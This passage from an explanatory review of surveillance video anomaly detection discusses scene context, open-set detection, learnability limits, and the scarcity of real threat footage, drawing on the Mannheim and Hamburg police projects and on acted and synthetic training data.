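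Most of this improvement may not come from context. In the 2026 paper, Cao and colleagues added one component at a time to a basic version of their detector and tested it on ShanghaiTech. Scene information raised the AUROC from 76.4% to 76.9%, while comparing the cleaned-up frames with the originals raised it to 82.1%. When they calculated the AUROC within each video and averaged the results, scene information raised it more, from 84.1% to 86.3%. ShanghaiTech has no scene-dependent anomalies, so it is not the best test of scene information. But on NWPU Campus itself, where the task was to predict anomalies shortly before they happened, scene information added only half a percentage point.

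*CRCL* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It pools all 43 scenes into one training set and is designed to remove the scene's influence on what the network learns. Its AUROC was 69.7%, slightly higher than the 2023 detector achieved with scene information. This suggests that the choice of network matters at least as much as the use of scene information, but it doesn't show that ignoring the scene is better, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

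Pan and colleagues instead removed the location-dependent anomalies from the test. They kept 64 of the 124 anomalous videos, choosing events such as stealing, fighting and climbing that would be anomalous anywhere. Their detector still reached only 72.4%, so NWPU Campus appears to be difficult for reasons other than context. Four volunteers who watched the footage reached 90.4% at predicting whether an anomaly would begin within three seconds, compared with 69.1% for the 2026 detector, though the acting may have given them clues.

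None of these scores measures how well context separates harmful deviations from harmless ones. The 28 classes include battering and stealing, but also dogs, crossing a lawn and playing with water. The labels treat all of them equally, so a detector could improve its AUROC by detecting more of the harmless events.

### The cleaner and the burglar

*Out of Context (2026)* argues that a model which pools all conditions cannot distinguish changes of context from genuine abnormality, so researchers should define abnormality conditionally. This is right about changes of context, but a conditional definition still treats anything people don't usually do in a given context as abnormal, including harmless things.

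Suppose a burglar comes to the loading door at 3 a.m. one night, and a cleaner comes at the same hour another night because a pipe has burst. If the features record only a person at the door, both visits have a conditional probability of 0.001 and get the same score. More detailed features might record the cleaner's mop and the burglar's crowbar, but both could be equally improbable at that hour. If the cleaner came every night, however, the software would learn the routine and stop sending alerts.

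The odds that an act is harmful, given the act and its context, are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x, t)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid x, t)} = \frac{q(x \mid t)}{p(x \mid t)} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid t)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid t)}$$

where $q(x \mid t)$ is the density of harmful behaviour in that context. A context-aware rarity detector estimates $p(x \mid t)$ and nothing else in this formula. The mop and the crowbar differ in $q(x \mid t)$.

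Context can still be very useful when people who cause harm come at different times from everyone else. At the loading door, someone is present for about 53,000 minutes a year, but only about 350 of those minutes are outside working hours. If each visit outside working hours lasts a minute and triggers an alert, and one of those visits is a burglary, a guard who checks every alert will find one burglary in about 350 alerts. Without using the time of day to select footage, the guard would have to check about 150 times as much.

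That gain depends on the burglar coming at night. A thief who walks in at noon dressed as a delivery driver is harder to detect once the software takes the hour into account, because the probability of a person at the door rises from 0.10 to 0.30. So context makes offenders easier to detect if they avoid crowds but harder to detect if they hide in them, and engineers need to know something about $q$ to tell which kind they face.

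### Finer context leaves fewer examples

If the hour helps, engineers might also add the day of the week, the weather and the exact spot, but each addition divides the same footage into smaller parts. NWPU Campus has 12 hours of training video, which is a lot for this field, but only about 17 minutes per camera. Spread evenly over the day, that would be 42 seconds for each hour.

The effect on alerts can be counted using 10,000 ordinary tracks from the invented walkway, 450 of which (4.5%) show someone standing for a long time. This example assumes that such standing is about equally common at every hour, on every day and along the whole walkway, so context makes no real difference.

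| Context recorded | Number of conditions | Tracks per condition | Long standing per condition | Conditions with no long standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 | 450 | 0% |
| Hour | 24 | 417 | 19 | 0% |
| Hour and one of ten stretches | 240 | 42 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Hour, stretch and day of the week | 1,680 | 6 | 0.27 | 76% |

With the finest division, three-quarters of the conditions contain no example of someone standing for a long time, so the software estimates the probability of that behaviour there as zero. If the camera then records another 10,000 ordinary tracks, about 344 of the 450 people who stand for a long time will set off an alert. If the software used no context, none of the 450 would set off an alert for the same behaviour.

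The same thing happens much sooner to rarer harmless acts. A wheelchair user who passes once a week may be the first the software has recorded at four o'clock on a Tuesday.

More footage helps, but each new kind of context multiplies the number of conditions, while footage accumulates only day by day. Engineers can also let conditions share information, for example by merging neighbouring hours. Cao and colleagues share information across scenes by training one network on all of them and giving it the scene as an additional input. Sharing works if the merged conditions are alike, but otherwise it brings back the problem of the pooled model, which had to apply the same standard to the loading dock and the school.

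### Places with known rules

The best case for context comes from places where people behave as they do because of a danger. Almost nobody walks on a railway line or drives the wrong way along a motorway, mainly because doing so can kill. In such places, a low $p(x \mid t)$ is some evidence of harm, because the people who set and follow the rules have already taken the harm into account.

A rarity detector can learn some of this from which areas stay empty. But an area may also be empty because it is muddy or leads nowhere, and the footage alone doesn't show the reason. If a shortcut across the railway line becomes popular, a detector that keeps learning will eventually stop flagging it.

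An operator who knows the rule can set it directly by marking the track on the picture and asking for an alert whenever a person enters it. This definition of an anomaly no longer depends on rarity, so it works from the first day, needs no examples, and keeps working however many people break the rule.

Labels are another way to supply the same knowledge. Mishra and colleagues trained their system on 23,000 labelled synthetic images of subjects in suitable and unsuitable settings. They included labelled anomalies because, in their view, a system has to learn from both compatible and incompatible pairings. The system could therefore learn which combinations were wrong from the labels, rather than from how often they occurred. On 1,026 real photographs, its AUROC was 80.2%, compared with 73.1% for the next best system, a general vision-language model not trained on the task.

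Even when the rule is known, breaking it is only a rough sign of harm. A maintenance worker on the track has permission to be there, and the rule against crossing a lawn on the NWPU campus mainly protects the grass. The useful context for the worker, and for the cleaner at 3 a.m., is a work schedule or a record of who unlocked the door, and more footage from the camera would not provide either.

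## Can a detector find kinds of harm that nobody listed?

A rule against walking on a railway line covers only the harm its author had in mind, and a network trained on thirteen kinds of crime may miss other kinds. A rarity detector needs no list of harms, but it also flags harmless things that are rare, such as wheelchairs. Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches in what they call open-set detection. They train a detector on normal data and a few kinds of anomaly, then test it on kinds that were absent from training.

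### Closed sets and open space

In a closed-set task, every kind of thing in the test also appears in training, as all thirteen crime categories do in UCF-Crime, whereas an open-set test includes new kinds. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formalised the difference with the example of a classifier that learns to recognise dogs from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. A standard classifier draws a boundary between the dogs and the rest, and labels everything on the dogs' side a dog, however little it resembles the dogs in the training pictures, so it could easily mistake a raccoon for a dog.

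Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from any known data "open space", and measure how much of it a classifier claims:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space labelled "dog", and $S_O$ is a large region that contains $O$ and all the training dogs. The ratio is the share of the "dog" region that lies far from any known dog. Training minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the errors on the training pictures.

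Suppose a system has to recognise runners by speed alone, on a scale from 0 to 10 metres per second. It learns from walkers at 1 to 2 and runners at 4 to 5. An ordinary classifier puts the boundary halfway between the groups, at 3, and labels everything from 3 to 10 as running. If speeds within 0.5 of a known runner count as near the data, then 5 of those 7 units are open space, so the open-space risk is 71%. Adding an upper limit at 6 cuts the risk to 33%, and the system no longer mistakes an electric scooter at 9 metres per second for a runner.

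This remedy works because a recognition system can label an input "unknown". Scheirer and colleagues argue that there is no reason to prefer any label for inputs far from known data. An anomaly detector can only score behaviour on a scale from normal to anomalous, so its engineers have to decide how it should score unfamiliar behaviour. Low scores would make the detector miss unfamiliar harms, while high scores would make it flag unfamiliar but harmless acts. Open-set anomaly detectors generally give high scores, so they use the rarity definition for behaviour their labels don't cover.

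### Separate scores for seen, simulated and unseen anomalies

In *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, Ding, Pang and Shen (2022) train a detector on many normal images and one or ten labelled anomalies. The detector should give higher scores to anomalies of every type than to normal images, including types with no labelled example. The data are images of manufactured products, medical scans and images of the surface of Mars, so the results do not transfer directly to video.

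They were trying to prevent a detector from learning its few examples too narrowly. A colour stain on leather, for instance, looks nothing like a fold or a cut. Their system computes four scores from features that one shared network extracts:

1. **Seen anomalies.** The first part scores every small patch of the image and averages the highest 10%. It learns from the labelled anomalies.
2. **Simulated anomalies.** The second part works the same way but learns from artificial defects. The software copies a random rectangle from a normal image, changes its colours and pastes it elsewhere in the image. For medical scans, it uses images from an unrelated medical dataset instead.
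3. **Residual anomalies.** The third part averages the features of five normal images, subtracts the features of the new image and scores the difference. This is meant to catch unseen types that differ only slightly from normal.
4. **Normality.** The fourth part scores how normal the image looks as a whole.

The final score is the sum of the first three scores minus the fourth. No part learns from a real example of an unseen type, because the third also trains on the labelled and simulated anomalies.

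Ding and colleagues ran two tests. In the mixed test, they drew the labelled examples at random from all anomaly types. In the harder test, all the examples came from one type, which they removed from the test images. The table gives their method's AUROC with ten labelled anomalies, the AUROC of an existing method trained only on normal images, and the newer results from *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026).

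| Images | Normal images only, unseen types | Ding and colleagues, mixed types | Ding and colleagues, unseen types | *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching*, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric defects (AITEX) | 58.0% | 89.3% | 73.3% | 81.6% |
| Solar cell defects (ELPV) | 73.7% | 84.5% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| Surface of Mars (Mastcam) | 64.4% | 84.8% | 69.5% | 81.5% |
| Medical lesions (Hyper-Kvasir) | 40.3% | 83.4% | 84.4% | 87.3% |

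Ding and colleagues' system did clearly worse on unseen types of anomaly on three of the four datasets. The gap between seen and unseen types may be larger than the table suggests, because the mixed test can also include some unseen types. The 2026 method closes much of the gap, and labelled anomalies of one type now help considerably in detecting others.

Labelled anomalies can also make a detector worse at finding unseen types. On the Mars images, an older detector trained on ten labelled anomalies scored 58.8% on unseen types, below the 64.4% of the method that used none.

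### From labelled videos to unseen crimes

Zhu, Bao and Yu (2022), in *Towards Open Set Video Anomaly Detection*, applied the idea to surveillance footage, using labels that cover whole videos. Their training has four stages:

1. A network already trained to recognise human actions turns each clip of 16 frames into features. A second network adjusts the features so that clips close in time, or similar in appearance, share information. Training also pulls normal clips together and pushes them away from known anomalies.
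2. A classifier estimates the evidence that a clip is anomalous, $\alpha_+$, and the evidence that it is normal, $\alpha_-$. The anomaly score is $\alpha_+/(\alpha_+ + \alpha_-)$ and the uncertainty is $2/(\alpha_+ + \alpha_-)$. Values of 9 and 1 give a score of 0.9, as do 90 and 10, but the uncertainty falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Most clips in an anomalous video are uneventful, so the software keeps only those with a high score and enough evidence.
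3. A model called a normalising flow learns the density $p$ of normal clips. The software draws artificial clips from the model and keeps those with a density at or below a threshold $\epsilon$.
4. The classifier trains again on normal clips, the selected anomalies and these artificial ones.

The third stage selects examples by $p(x) \le \epsilon$, which is the rarity definition's formula with a different letter for the threshold. The fourth stage labels them as anomalies. A wheelchair that rarely appears in the normal footage could therefore resemble the artificial anomalies and get a high score, even though nobody labelled wheelchairs as anomalous.

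On UCF-Crime, the AUROC was 76.7% when training included one of the thirteen types of crime and 80.1% when it included nine. The best method in the comparison that used only normal videos reached 70.5%. Zhu, Bao and Yu were surprised by how well training on one type worked, and suggest that types such as abuse, assault and vandalism have a lot in common. The number of types mattered far more on XD-Violence, where average precision was 45.7% with one of six types and 69.6% with four. Removing types also removed training videos, so some of that difference may come from having fewer examples.

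These scores cover seen and unseen types together. They can still be partly separated, because AUROC is an average over the anomalous frames:

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{seen}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{unseen}}$$

where $w$ is the share of anomalous frames that belong to seen types. If each of the thirteen types supplied an equal share, then $w$ would be 1/13 with one type seen. Even a perfect score on that type would leave at least 74.8% for the other twelve. With nine types seen, the total says much less: 85% on seen types and 69% on unseen ones would give about the same 80.1% as equal scores on both.

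So *No Need For Real Anomaly* (2026) goes too far in stating that detectors trained on labelled videos can recognise only the types in their training set. But the artificial anomalies may explain little of the system's success. In a stripped-down version trained on one type, using them instead of random noise raised average precision on XD-Violence only from 40.9% to 41.8%. The UCF-Crime result could also reflect familiar settings rather than an ability to recognise new types. Liu and colleagues found that detectors learn the settings in which anomalies occur, and a detector that has learned from robbery videos to associate cramped shops with anomalies would also do well on shoplifting.

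### UBnormal

Acsintoae, Florescu and colleagues (2021), in *UBnormal*, made a dataset for open-set video detection by animating virtual people and vehicles over photographs of 29 real places. They count seven acts as normal in every scene: walking, standing, sitting, yelling, talking with others, talking on the phone, and texting while walking. They divide 22 types of anomaly into three groups with no type in common:

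| Part of the dataset | Types of anomaly |
|---|---|
| Training | Falling, dancing, crawling, stumbling, walking injured, running injured |
| Validation (for adjusting the detector) | Fighting, stealing, sleeping, turning in a circle |
| Test | Running, jumping, shuffling, walking drunk, lying down, having a seizure, jaywalking, driving outside a lane, car crash, car accident involving people, fire, smoke |

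Some of the test types differ only slightly from types in the training group. Learning "running injured" helps a detector recognise "running", and "stumbling" probably looks a lot like "walking drunk", but fire resembles nothing in the training group. How new an unseen type is therefore depends on how finely the dataset's makers divided their list. They also put fighting and stealing, the two clearest threats, in the validation group, so the test score does not cover either.

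The best detector Acsintoae and colleagues tried, an action-recognition network, reached an AUROC of 68.5% on the test types. After further training on UBnormal, the network that Sultani and colleagues designed for UCF-Crime reached 50.3%, about the same as guessing. A third detector, which learns from normal footage and artificial anomalies, improved only from 59.3% to 61.3% when the six labelled types were added to its training data.

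These figures don't include a score for seen types, because the training types never appear in the test. The action-recognition network scored 86.1% on the validation types, which were also absent from training. Its results on the two sets of unseen types were almost 18 points apart, so a score for "unseen anomalies" depends heavily on which types the test contains.

*The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that vision-language models are gradually replacing this line of work, but researchers still use the UBnormal dataset. *PARSEE-VAD* (2026) applies a vision-language model to it without training on any anomalies, and Yin and colleagues test their eight fixed hazards on it. In both cases, "unseen" no longer has its original meaning. A general model has very probably already processed pictures of car crashes and fires, and a detector with eight hazards written into it is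 working from a closed list. General knowledge doesn't make vision-language models reliable either. *GridVAD* (Eltahir, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models used directly as detectors alternate between missing anomalies and detecting ones that aren't there.

### When is detection learnable?

Experiments cover only a handful of unseen types, but an operator would like a guarantee for all of them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when such a guarantee is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They assume that the training data come from one distribution, which here is ordinary behaviour, and that the test data also include "out-of-distribution" examples from another, which the detector did not see in training. Detection is learnable if some training method, given enough data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector for every pair of distributions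 that might occur.

They prove that if any pair of distributions might occur, detection is not learnable by any non-trivial family of detectors. The obstacle is overlap, meaning behaviour that both distributions produce. Their 2022 proof concerns the error rate, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC.

Suppose a park has two paths, and ordinary visitors divide equally between them. All the thieves use one path, but nobody knows which. A detector that ranks the left path as more suspicious has an AUROC of 75% if the thieves are on the left and 25% if they are on the right. A detector that scores both paths equally gets 50% either way. Someone who knew which path the thieves used could always get 75%. But the footage of ordinary visitors is the same in both cases, so no amount of it would show which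 path that is.

Fang and colleagues prove that common kinds of detector can fail even when harmful and ordinary behaviour never overlap, because finite footage leaves gaps. An act that falls between two recorded ones might be harmful, or it might be ordinary behaviour not yet recorded. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detectors can still fail under a weaker standard, which sets no advance limit on the amount of data needed.

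Both teams also found conditions under which detection is learnable:

- **A finite set of possible observations.** If harmful and ordinary behaviour never overlap and the network is large enough, it can eventually learn every ordinary observation and flag the rest. A camera that records only "walking", "running" or "standing" meets the first requirement, but thieves walk too. Raw digital video also has a finite number of possible frames, though far too many for any training footage to cover.
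- **A minimum distance.** Every harmful act must differ from every ordinary one by more than some fixed amount in the features that the software measures. Someone climbing down onto a railway track may satisfy this. The pickpocket doesn't.
- **Smooth probabilities without overlap.** Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable if the density of either ordinary or harmful behaviour changes gradually. For ordinary behaviour, this means that a common way of crossing a square must have similar, slightly less common variants around it. Such variants would help fill the gaps in the footage.
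- **One rule that suits every possible threat.** When only a finite number of ordinary distributions are possible and the features stay within fixed limits, Fang and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. For each ordinary distribution, a single detector must come close to the best possible result on ordinary behaviour and on every threat that might accompany it. The park fails, because the two possible locations of the thieves require opposite rankings.

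A camera operator cannot check most of these conditions without knowing the threats. The theorems rule out a guarantee, but they do not imply that every detector will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties. The theorems also assume no labelled anomalies, whereas the systems of Ding and colleagues and of Zhu, Bao and Yu use them. Labels for robbery add information about robbery and similar acts, but not necessarily about unrelated harms.

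### Telling a new harm from a new harmless act

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would only separate ordinary behaviour from everything else. It would flag both the first delivery robot on a campus and the first arson attack, because both fall outside the training distribution. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), which concerns anomalies in networks of linked data, argues that a detector trained on one type of anomaly can recognise an unseen type only as a departure from normality. This leaves out unseen types that resemble the labelled one, as abuse may resemble assault. But it seems right for a harm that resembles nothing on the list, and the delivery robot would be a departure from normality too.

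The experiments on unseen types do not test whether a detector can tell harm from mere unfamiliarity. Their unseen types come from lists of things that people had already judged anomalous, and their negatives are familiar kinds of normal data. This may be enough for the Mars images, since a geologist has reason to look at a rock simply because it is unfamiliar, but a guard has no such reason to look at every unfamiliar act. UBnormal labels jumping and shuffling as anomalies, so a detector that correctly judged them harmless would score lower.

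To test this, researchers could leave some harmful and some harmless acts out of the training data. On the university walkway, the new harms might include someone dragging an unconscious person away, and the new harmless acts might include students dragging a mattress to a dormitory. Researchers would film both groups with the same cameras, so that the setting doesn't indicate which acts are harmful. They could then keep only pairs of harmful and harmless clips that a rarity detector scores as equally unusual. People who had not designed the detector being tested would choose the harms, preferably from incidents that happened after its training ended, since a vision-language model might otherwise have been trained on them. Human viewers would judge the same clips, to show how well people can recognise the harm from the footage alone.

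The main result would be the AUROC for new harms against new harmless acts. A detector that responds only to unfamiliarity would score about 50%, however well it separates both from ordinary walking. Researchers would have to report this figure separately. Suppose such a detector separates new harms perfectly from familiar behaviour, and new harmless acts make up 1% of the negatives. Its overall AUROC would be

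$$0.99 \times 100\% + 0.01 \times 50\% = 99.5\%$$

and the failure would be almost invisible. The researchers should also give the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold and test on footage from elsewhere, as *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) recommends for surveillance detectors in general.

This experiment is not standard practice. *STEP* (2026), which detects anomalies from body poses, and *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) both use the AUROC over all of UBnormal's test frames, where the normal acts are the same seven as in training. Liu and colleagues came closer by generating harmless clips in the settings of known anomalies, but they did not pair new harmless acts with equally unusual new harms.

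*ESOM* (2026) includes a test with an unusual but harmless event, a pet entering a meeting room. It pairs the video with two written definitions, one that makes the pet an anomaly and one that makes it normal. This tests whether a model applies the definition it receives, while the person who writes the definition judges what is harmful.

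## Why is there no labelled collection of threats to train on?

A detector that ranks events by the likelihood ratio needs a sample of harmful behaviour to compare with ordinary behaviour. Ordinary footage is plentiful, but Ruff and colleagues point out that labelled anomalies often don't exist, and that when they do, there are usually too few to represent every kind. Collecting more footage would solve only part of this problem.

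### What a usable sample would contain

Harmful behaviour at any one place is a mixture of types, so the threat distribution has the form

$$q(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, q_k(x)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of harmful events that belong to type $k$, and $q_k(x)$ is the density of that type as this camera would record it. To estimate $q$, engineers need a list of the types that matter and examples of each from this camera or a very similar one. They also need shares that match what happens at the site, and labels that competent people agree on.

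UCF-Crime provides a list of thirteen kinds of event and some examples, which annotators found by searching video sites. But the examples come from unrelated cameras, the dataset's makers chose the mix of videos, and later annotators disagreed with many of the labels.

### Obstacles that more footage would reduce

Serious events are rare on any one camera. In the German city of Mannheim, police watch several squares and streets by camera. The state's interior ministry reported to parliament, in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023), that officers at the monitors noticed 552 incidents that concerned the police from January to October 2023. Patrols intervened immediately in 334 of them, and 185 of those involved a suspected crime.

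With about 70 cameras, that is roughly one suspected crime per camera every four months. If each lasted a minute and appeared on one camera, about one minute of footage in 166,000 showed a suspected crime. The officers probably missed some crimes, but the 185 suspected crimes also include nonviolent ones.

Harm also takes many forms. At Mannheim's rate, one camera would record about 30 suspected crimes in ten years. A type that makes up 2% of all crimes would have about a 55% chance ($0.98^{30}$) of not appearing among those 30. All of Mannheim's cameras together would record 30 in under two months, so pooling footage helps with both the rarity of harm and its variety.

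Ramachandra and colleagues consider it unrealistic to collect video of every possible anomalous event, and expensive to collect even a few. A collection also can't include a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out.

### Obstacles that more footage would leave in place

**Intent is often invisible.** Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told a hearing on behaviour recognition in Berlin's parliament that software can hardly distinguish someone running for a bus from someone running away (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll* [transcript], 2026).

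Suppose that in 2% of clips where one person has both arms around another's neck, the first person is strangling the second. An engineer could estimate this share with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points from 100 labelled clips, or 0.14 points from 10,000. But the extra clips would not make the software any better at telling which ones show a strangling. For that, it would need different information, such as sound or footage of the minutes before the two people touched.

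**Sites differ on what is forbidden.** Gates and Taylor made this point about computer networks, but the rules can also change over time at a single site. In the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025), the ministry explains that state law lets the software look only for behaviour that suggests a crime. This excludes a person lying helpless on the ground after a medical emergency, though the government would like to add such cases. If it does, existing clips of people collapsing will change from negative examples to positive ones. A collection could avoid some of this trouble by labelling the event itself, such as "person falls", and letting each site decide which events matter.

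**Available incidents are a biased selection.** Schwarzbeck (2025), in *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen*, reports that Mannheim's police keep footage for at least 72 hours, and scenes that concern them for up to 28 days or longer if they need them as evidence. A theft that nobody notices in time therefore probably disappears with the ordinary footage. If $d(x)$ is the chance that someone notices and saves an event, the saved events follow

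$$q_{\text{saved}}(x) \propto q(x)\,d(x)$$

Suppose a square has 50 assaults and 50 thefts, and people notice 80% of the assaults but only 10% of the thefts. The archive will contain 40 assaults and 5 thefts, so thefts will make up 11% of it instead of half. Collecting footage for ten times as long would not change that share. Uploaded videos have a further bias, because people choose which ones are worth posting.

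**People adapt.** In a 2022–23 survey of 5,487 Mannheim residents, very few said they avoided the monitored places or changed their behaviour there. Those who did tended to have less respect for rules and to be more willing to commit offences. In its answer to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the ministry treats this as a sign of success, which it may be, but the finding also suggests that footage from these places underrepresents the people most likely to offend. The survey covered camera surveillance, so it doesn't show whether anyone has learned which movements the software flags. If offenders did learn this, older examples would become less representative, and engineers would have to keep collecting new ones.

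### Limits on collecting and staging footage

Privacy law limits how much footage researchers can collect. At the Berlin hearing, Marx said Hamburg, which tests the same software as Mannheim, now keeps recordings for several months for training. He argued that this removes the system's supposed privacy advantage. Philipp Knopp, a social scientist who studied the Hamburg test, said images of anyone who uses the square there may now become training data. This is especially hard to avoid for homeless people who rely on the square.

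Publishing footage of real assaults would also expose the victims. A collection could contain only the positions of people's joints, which would remove faces and clothing. But Niklas Schrader, a member of Berlin's parliament, asked at the hearing whether a disability or another distinctive way of moving might still identify someone.

Staging threats with actors avoids filming strangers without their consent, but the actors can only pretend to punch and strangle each other. Asking them to injure each other or to panic for real would be unethical.

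### The Mannheim project

Mannheim's police have faced all of these problems since 3 December 2018, when they began testing software from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute for image analysis. They wanted it to recognise behaviour that suggests a crime and alert an officer. *Intelligente Videoüberwachung an Kriminalitätsbrennpunkten in Mannheim gestartet* (2018), an announcement by the detectives' association Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter, gives hitting, kicking and falling as examples. According to Rheinneckarblog, a local news site, the state invested about €700,000 and the city €900,000.

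The software turns each person into a stick figure with points at the joints and analyses how the limbs move. If it finds a suspicious pattern, an alarm sounds and a window next to the live picture shows the scene inside a yellow rectangle. An officer then decides whether to send a patrol.

Speakers at the Berlin hearing disagreed over the two definitions of an anomaly. Knopp described the software as detecting "atypical" movements. Markus Müller, a Fraunhofer researcher who works on it, replied that he doubts anyone can define atypical movement. He said his team trains a network only on kicking, hitting and strangling, and does not collect statistics on what is normal. By his account, the system would not react to a man walking through a pedestrian zone with a rifle raised, although that would be both rare and threatening.

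The police told Schwarzbeck that the software should also recognise ordinary activities such as walking, dancing, sitting and hugging, because it has to distinguish them from the behaviour that concerns the police. This is compatible with Müller's account if only the violent movements set off an alarm.

The project soon ran short of violent footage to train on. The ministry told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg in 2023 that no public training data existed, so the project had filmed 136 scripted scenes in 2020. Preparing these videos for training delayed the project, even with partly automated labelling. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*, Müller says that officers sent videos of themselves play-fighting because there were not enough real scuffles. They also sent recordings of real incidents, including one of a man slapping a woman's buttocks.

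| Date | Cameras connected to the software | Acted or synthetic training material |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not stated | 136 scripted scenes |
| February 2025 | 40 | Regular filming with officers, and some training with 3D models |
| October 2025 | 46 of 70 | Not stated |
| August 2026 | 59 of 72 | About 2,000 films, with 10,000 planned |

The software also confused harmless contact with violence. Müller told AlgorithmWatch that officers at first switched the feature off because it flagged so many movements, and that it later flagged hugs as strangling. He defended these alerts by saying that a hug can be unwanted, for example when a stranger grabs someone from behind. That possibility is a good reason for an officer to look at the scene, but a stick figure does not show whether the other person consented, so the software treats affectionate hugs the same way.

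Officers in Hamburg told Knopp's team about similar false alarms there, set off by hugs, children kicking footballs, people with prams and people lying on the ground. Even sitting with dangling legs seems to have caused unwanted alerts.

Eight years after the launch, there is still little public evidence of how well the system works. In 2023, the ministry called the system's results very reliable and robust, but said in the same answer that the project kept no standardised record of how many alarms were correct and that there was no experience yet of using the software in live operation. Officers now receive its alarms, but Kurz (2026), in the commentary *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah*, reports that the police have published neither error rates nor an independent evaluation. They also declined to tell her which 17 activity patterns the software is meant to recognise. Keeping the list secret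 may make it harder for offenders to adapt, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the patterns are good signs of crime.

The ministry had extended the project to November 2026 and planned an evaluation involving scientists for early 2027. Without waiting for that evaluation, the state's new coalition plans to combine behaviour analysis with face recognition, starting with a pilot in Mannheim and two other cities (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *Kameras sollen prüfen, wer und wie brav du bist*).

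### Acted footage

The advantage of acted scenes is that officers can film as many as they need, know exactly what each one shows, and perform in front of the cameras that the software will use. A shopkeeper told AlgorithmWatch that plain-clothes officers performed such scenes on a square in Mannheim in 2019.

The weakness is that actors may not move as real attackers do. Kurz doubts that police officers can reproduce the dynamics of a real brawl. The likelihood ratio shows why this matters. If $a(x)$ is the density of acted violence, a classifier that compares it with ordinary behaviour learns

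$$\frac{a(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \times \frac{a(x)}{q(x)}$$

The last factor is the error. It equals 1 only where the acted movement is as common in the performances as in real violence.

Suppose 70% of real fights are mostly grappling and 30% are mostly wide punches, but of the fights the officers perform, 20% are mostly grappling and 80% are mostly wide punches. Suppose also that 1% of ordinary clips look like grappling and 0.1% look like wide punches.

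| Movement | True ratio $q/p$ | Ratio learned from acting $a/p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Grappling | 70 | 20 |
| Wide punches | 300 | 800 |

With an alarm threshold of 50, a detector that had learned the true ratios would flag both. The detector trained on acted fights would flag only the punches, so it would miss 70% of real fights. Adding more acted scenes in the same proportions would not fix this.

Tests on acted scenes can hide the problem. The UMN dataset consists of 11 short clips in which a crowd behaves normally and then suddenly scatters. Ramachandra and colleagues note that these events are staged. Zhu and colleagues list a best AUROC of 99.6% for UMN and 82.1% for the real incidents in UCF-Crime. The datasets differ in many other ways, so acting explains only part of the gap. But staged events are usually clear, complete and in full view.

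Demonstrations of the technology have the same weakness. Burkard Dregger, a member of Berlin's parliament, described one in Stuttgart in which a man ran through a crowd with a large knife and officers disarmed him within 60 seconds. Marx replied that the scene was staged, with clear actions and none of the shadows, rain and overlapping bodies of an ordinary day.

In a more realistic test, Hamburg's police took the models trained in Mannheim and ran them on four cameras without further training, to see whether they would work elsewhere. Over three months at the Hansaplatz, a square with a high crime rate, the software raised more than 1,000 alerts according to Knopp, or 1,400 according to Marx. Both said that eleven incidents were relevant to the police, about 1% of the alerts, and Knopp mentioned only one suspected crime.

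The Hamburg police do not consider these figures very reliable. It is also unclear from them how much of the poor result came from acting, since the models were also trained on some real incidents, and the square was new to them. Even a good detector would have a low share of correct alerts where violence is rare. The number of incidents the software missed would help to separate these explanations, but neither witness gave it.

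### Synthetic and generated video

Computer animation can show injuries, weapons and crowds without putting anyone at risk. It suits Mannheim's software, which reduces people to stick figures and so doesn't need realistic skin or clothing, though the movements still have to be realistic. The ministry told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg in 2025 that the project was using a model partly trained with 3D models. It expected more reliable predictions as a result, but gave no measurement of any improvement.

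Acsintoae and colleagues used a separate network to make animated anomalies from UBnormal look more like real footage, then added them to a detector's training data. The detector's overall AUROC rose slightly on the real videos of Avenue and ShanghaiTech.

Newer work generates video clips from written descriptions. *GV-VAD* (2025) adds generated clips to the training videos of UCF-Crime and adjusts how strongly they influence the network. It reports better results than earlier methods on the real test videos. This shows that generated clips can usefully supplement real ones, but not that they can replace them, because the network also trained on real crimes of the same thirteen types.

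Generated clips may also contain flaws that distinguish them from real footage, which could explain some of the false alarms set off by the harmless clips that Liu and colleagues generated. A network trained on generated crimes and real normal footage could learn to recognise these flaws instead of the crimes. Generating the normal footage in the same way would remove that shortcut.

The best test would train the same detector three times, on real incidents, generated incidents and a mixture, and compare the results on real footage from a new place. Even if a generator made perfectly realistic video, someone would still have to decide what to generate. An engineer can ask for a hundred pickpockets, but the generator has no information about how pickpockets work at this station or how common they are there. In the equation for acted footage, the density of generated footage replaces $a(x)$,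 and the error factor remains.

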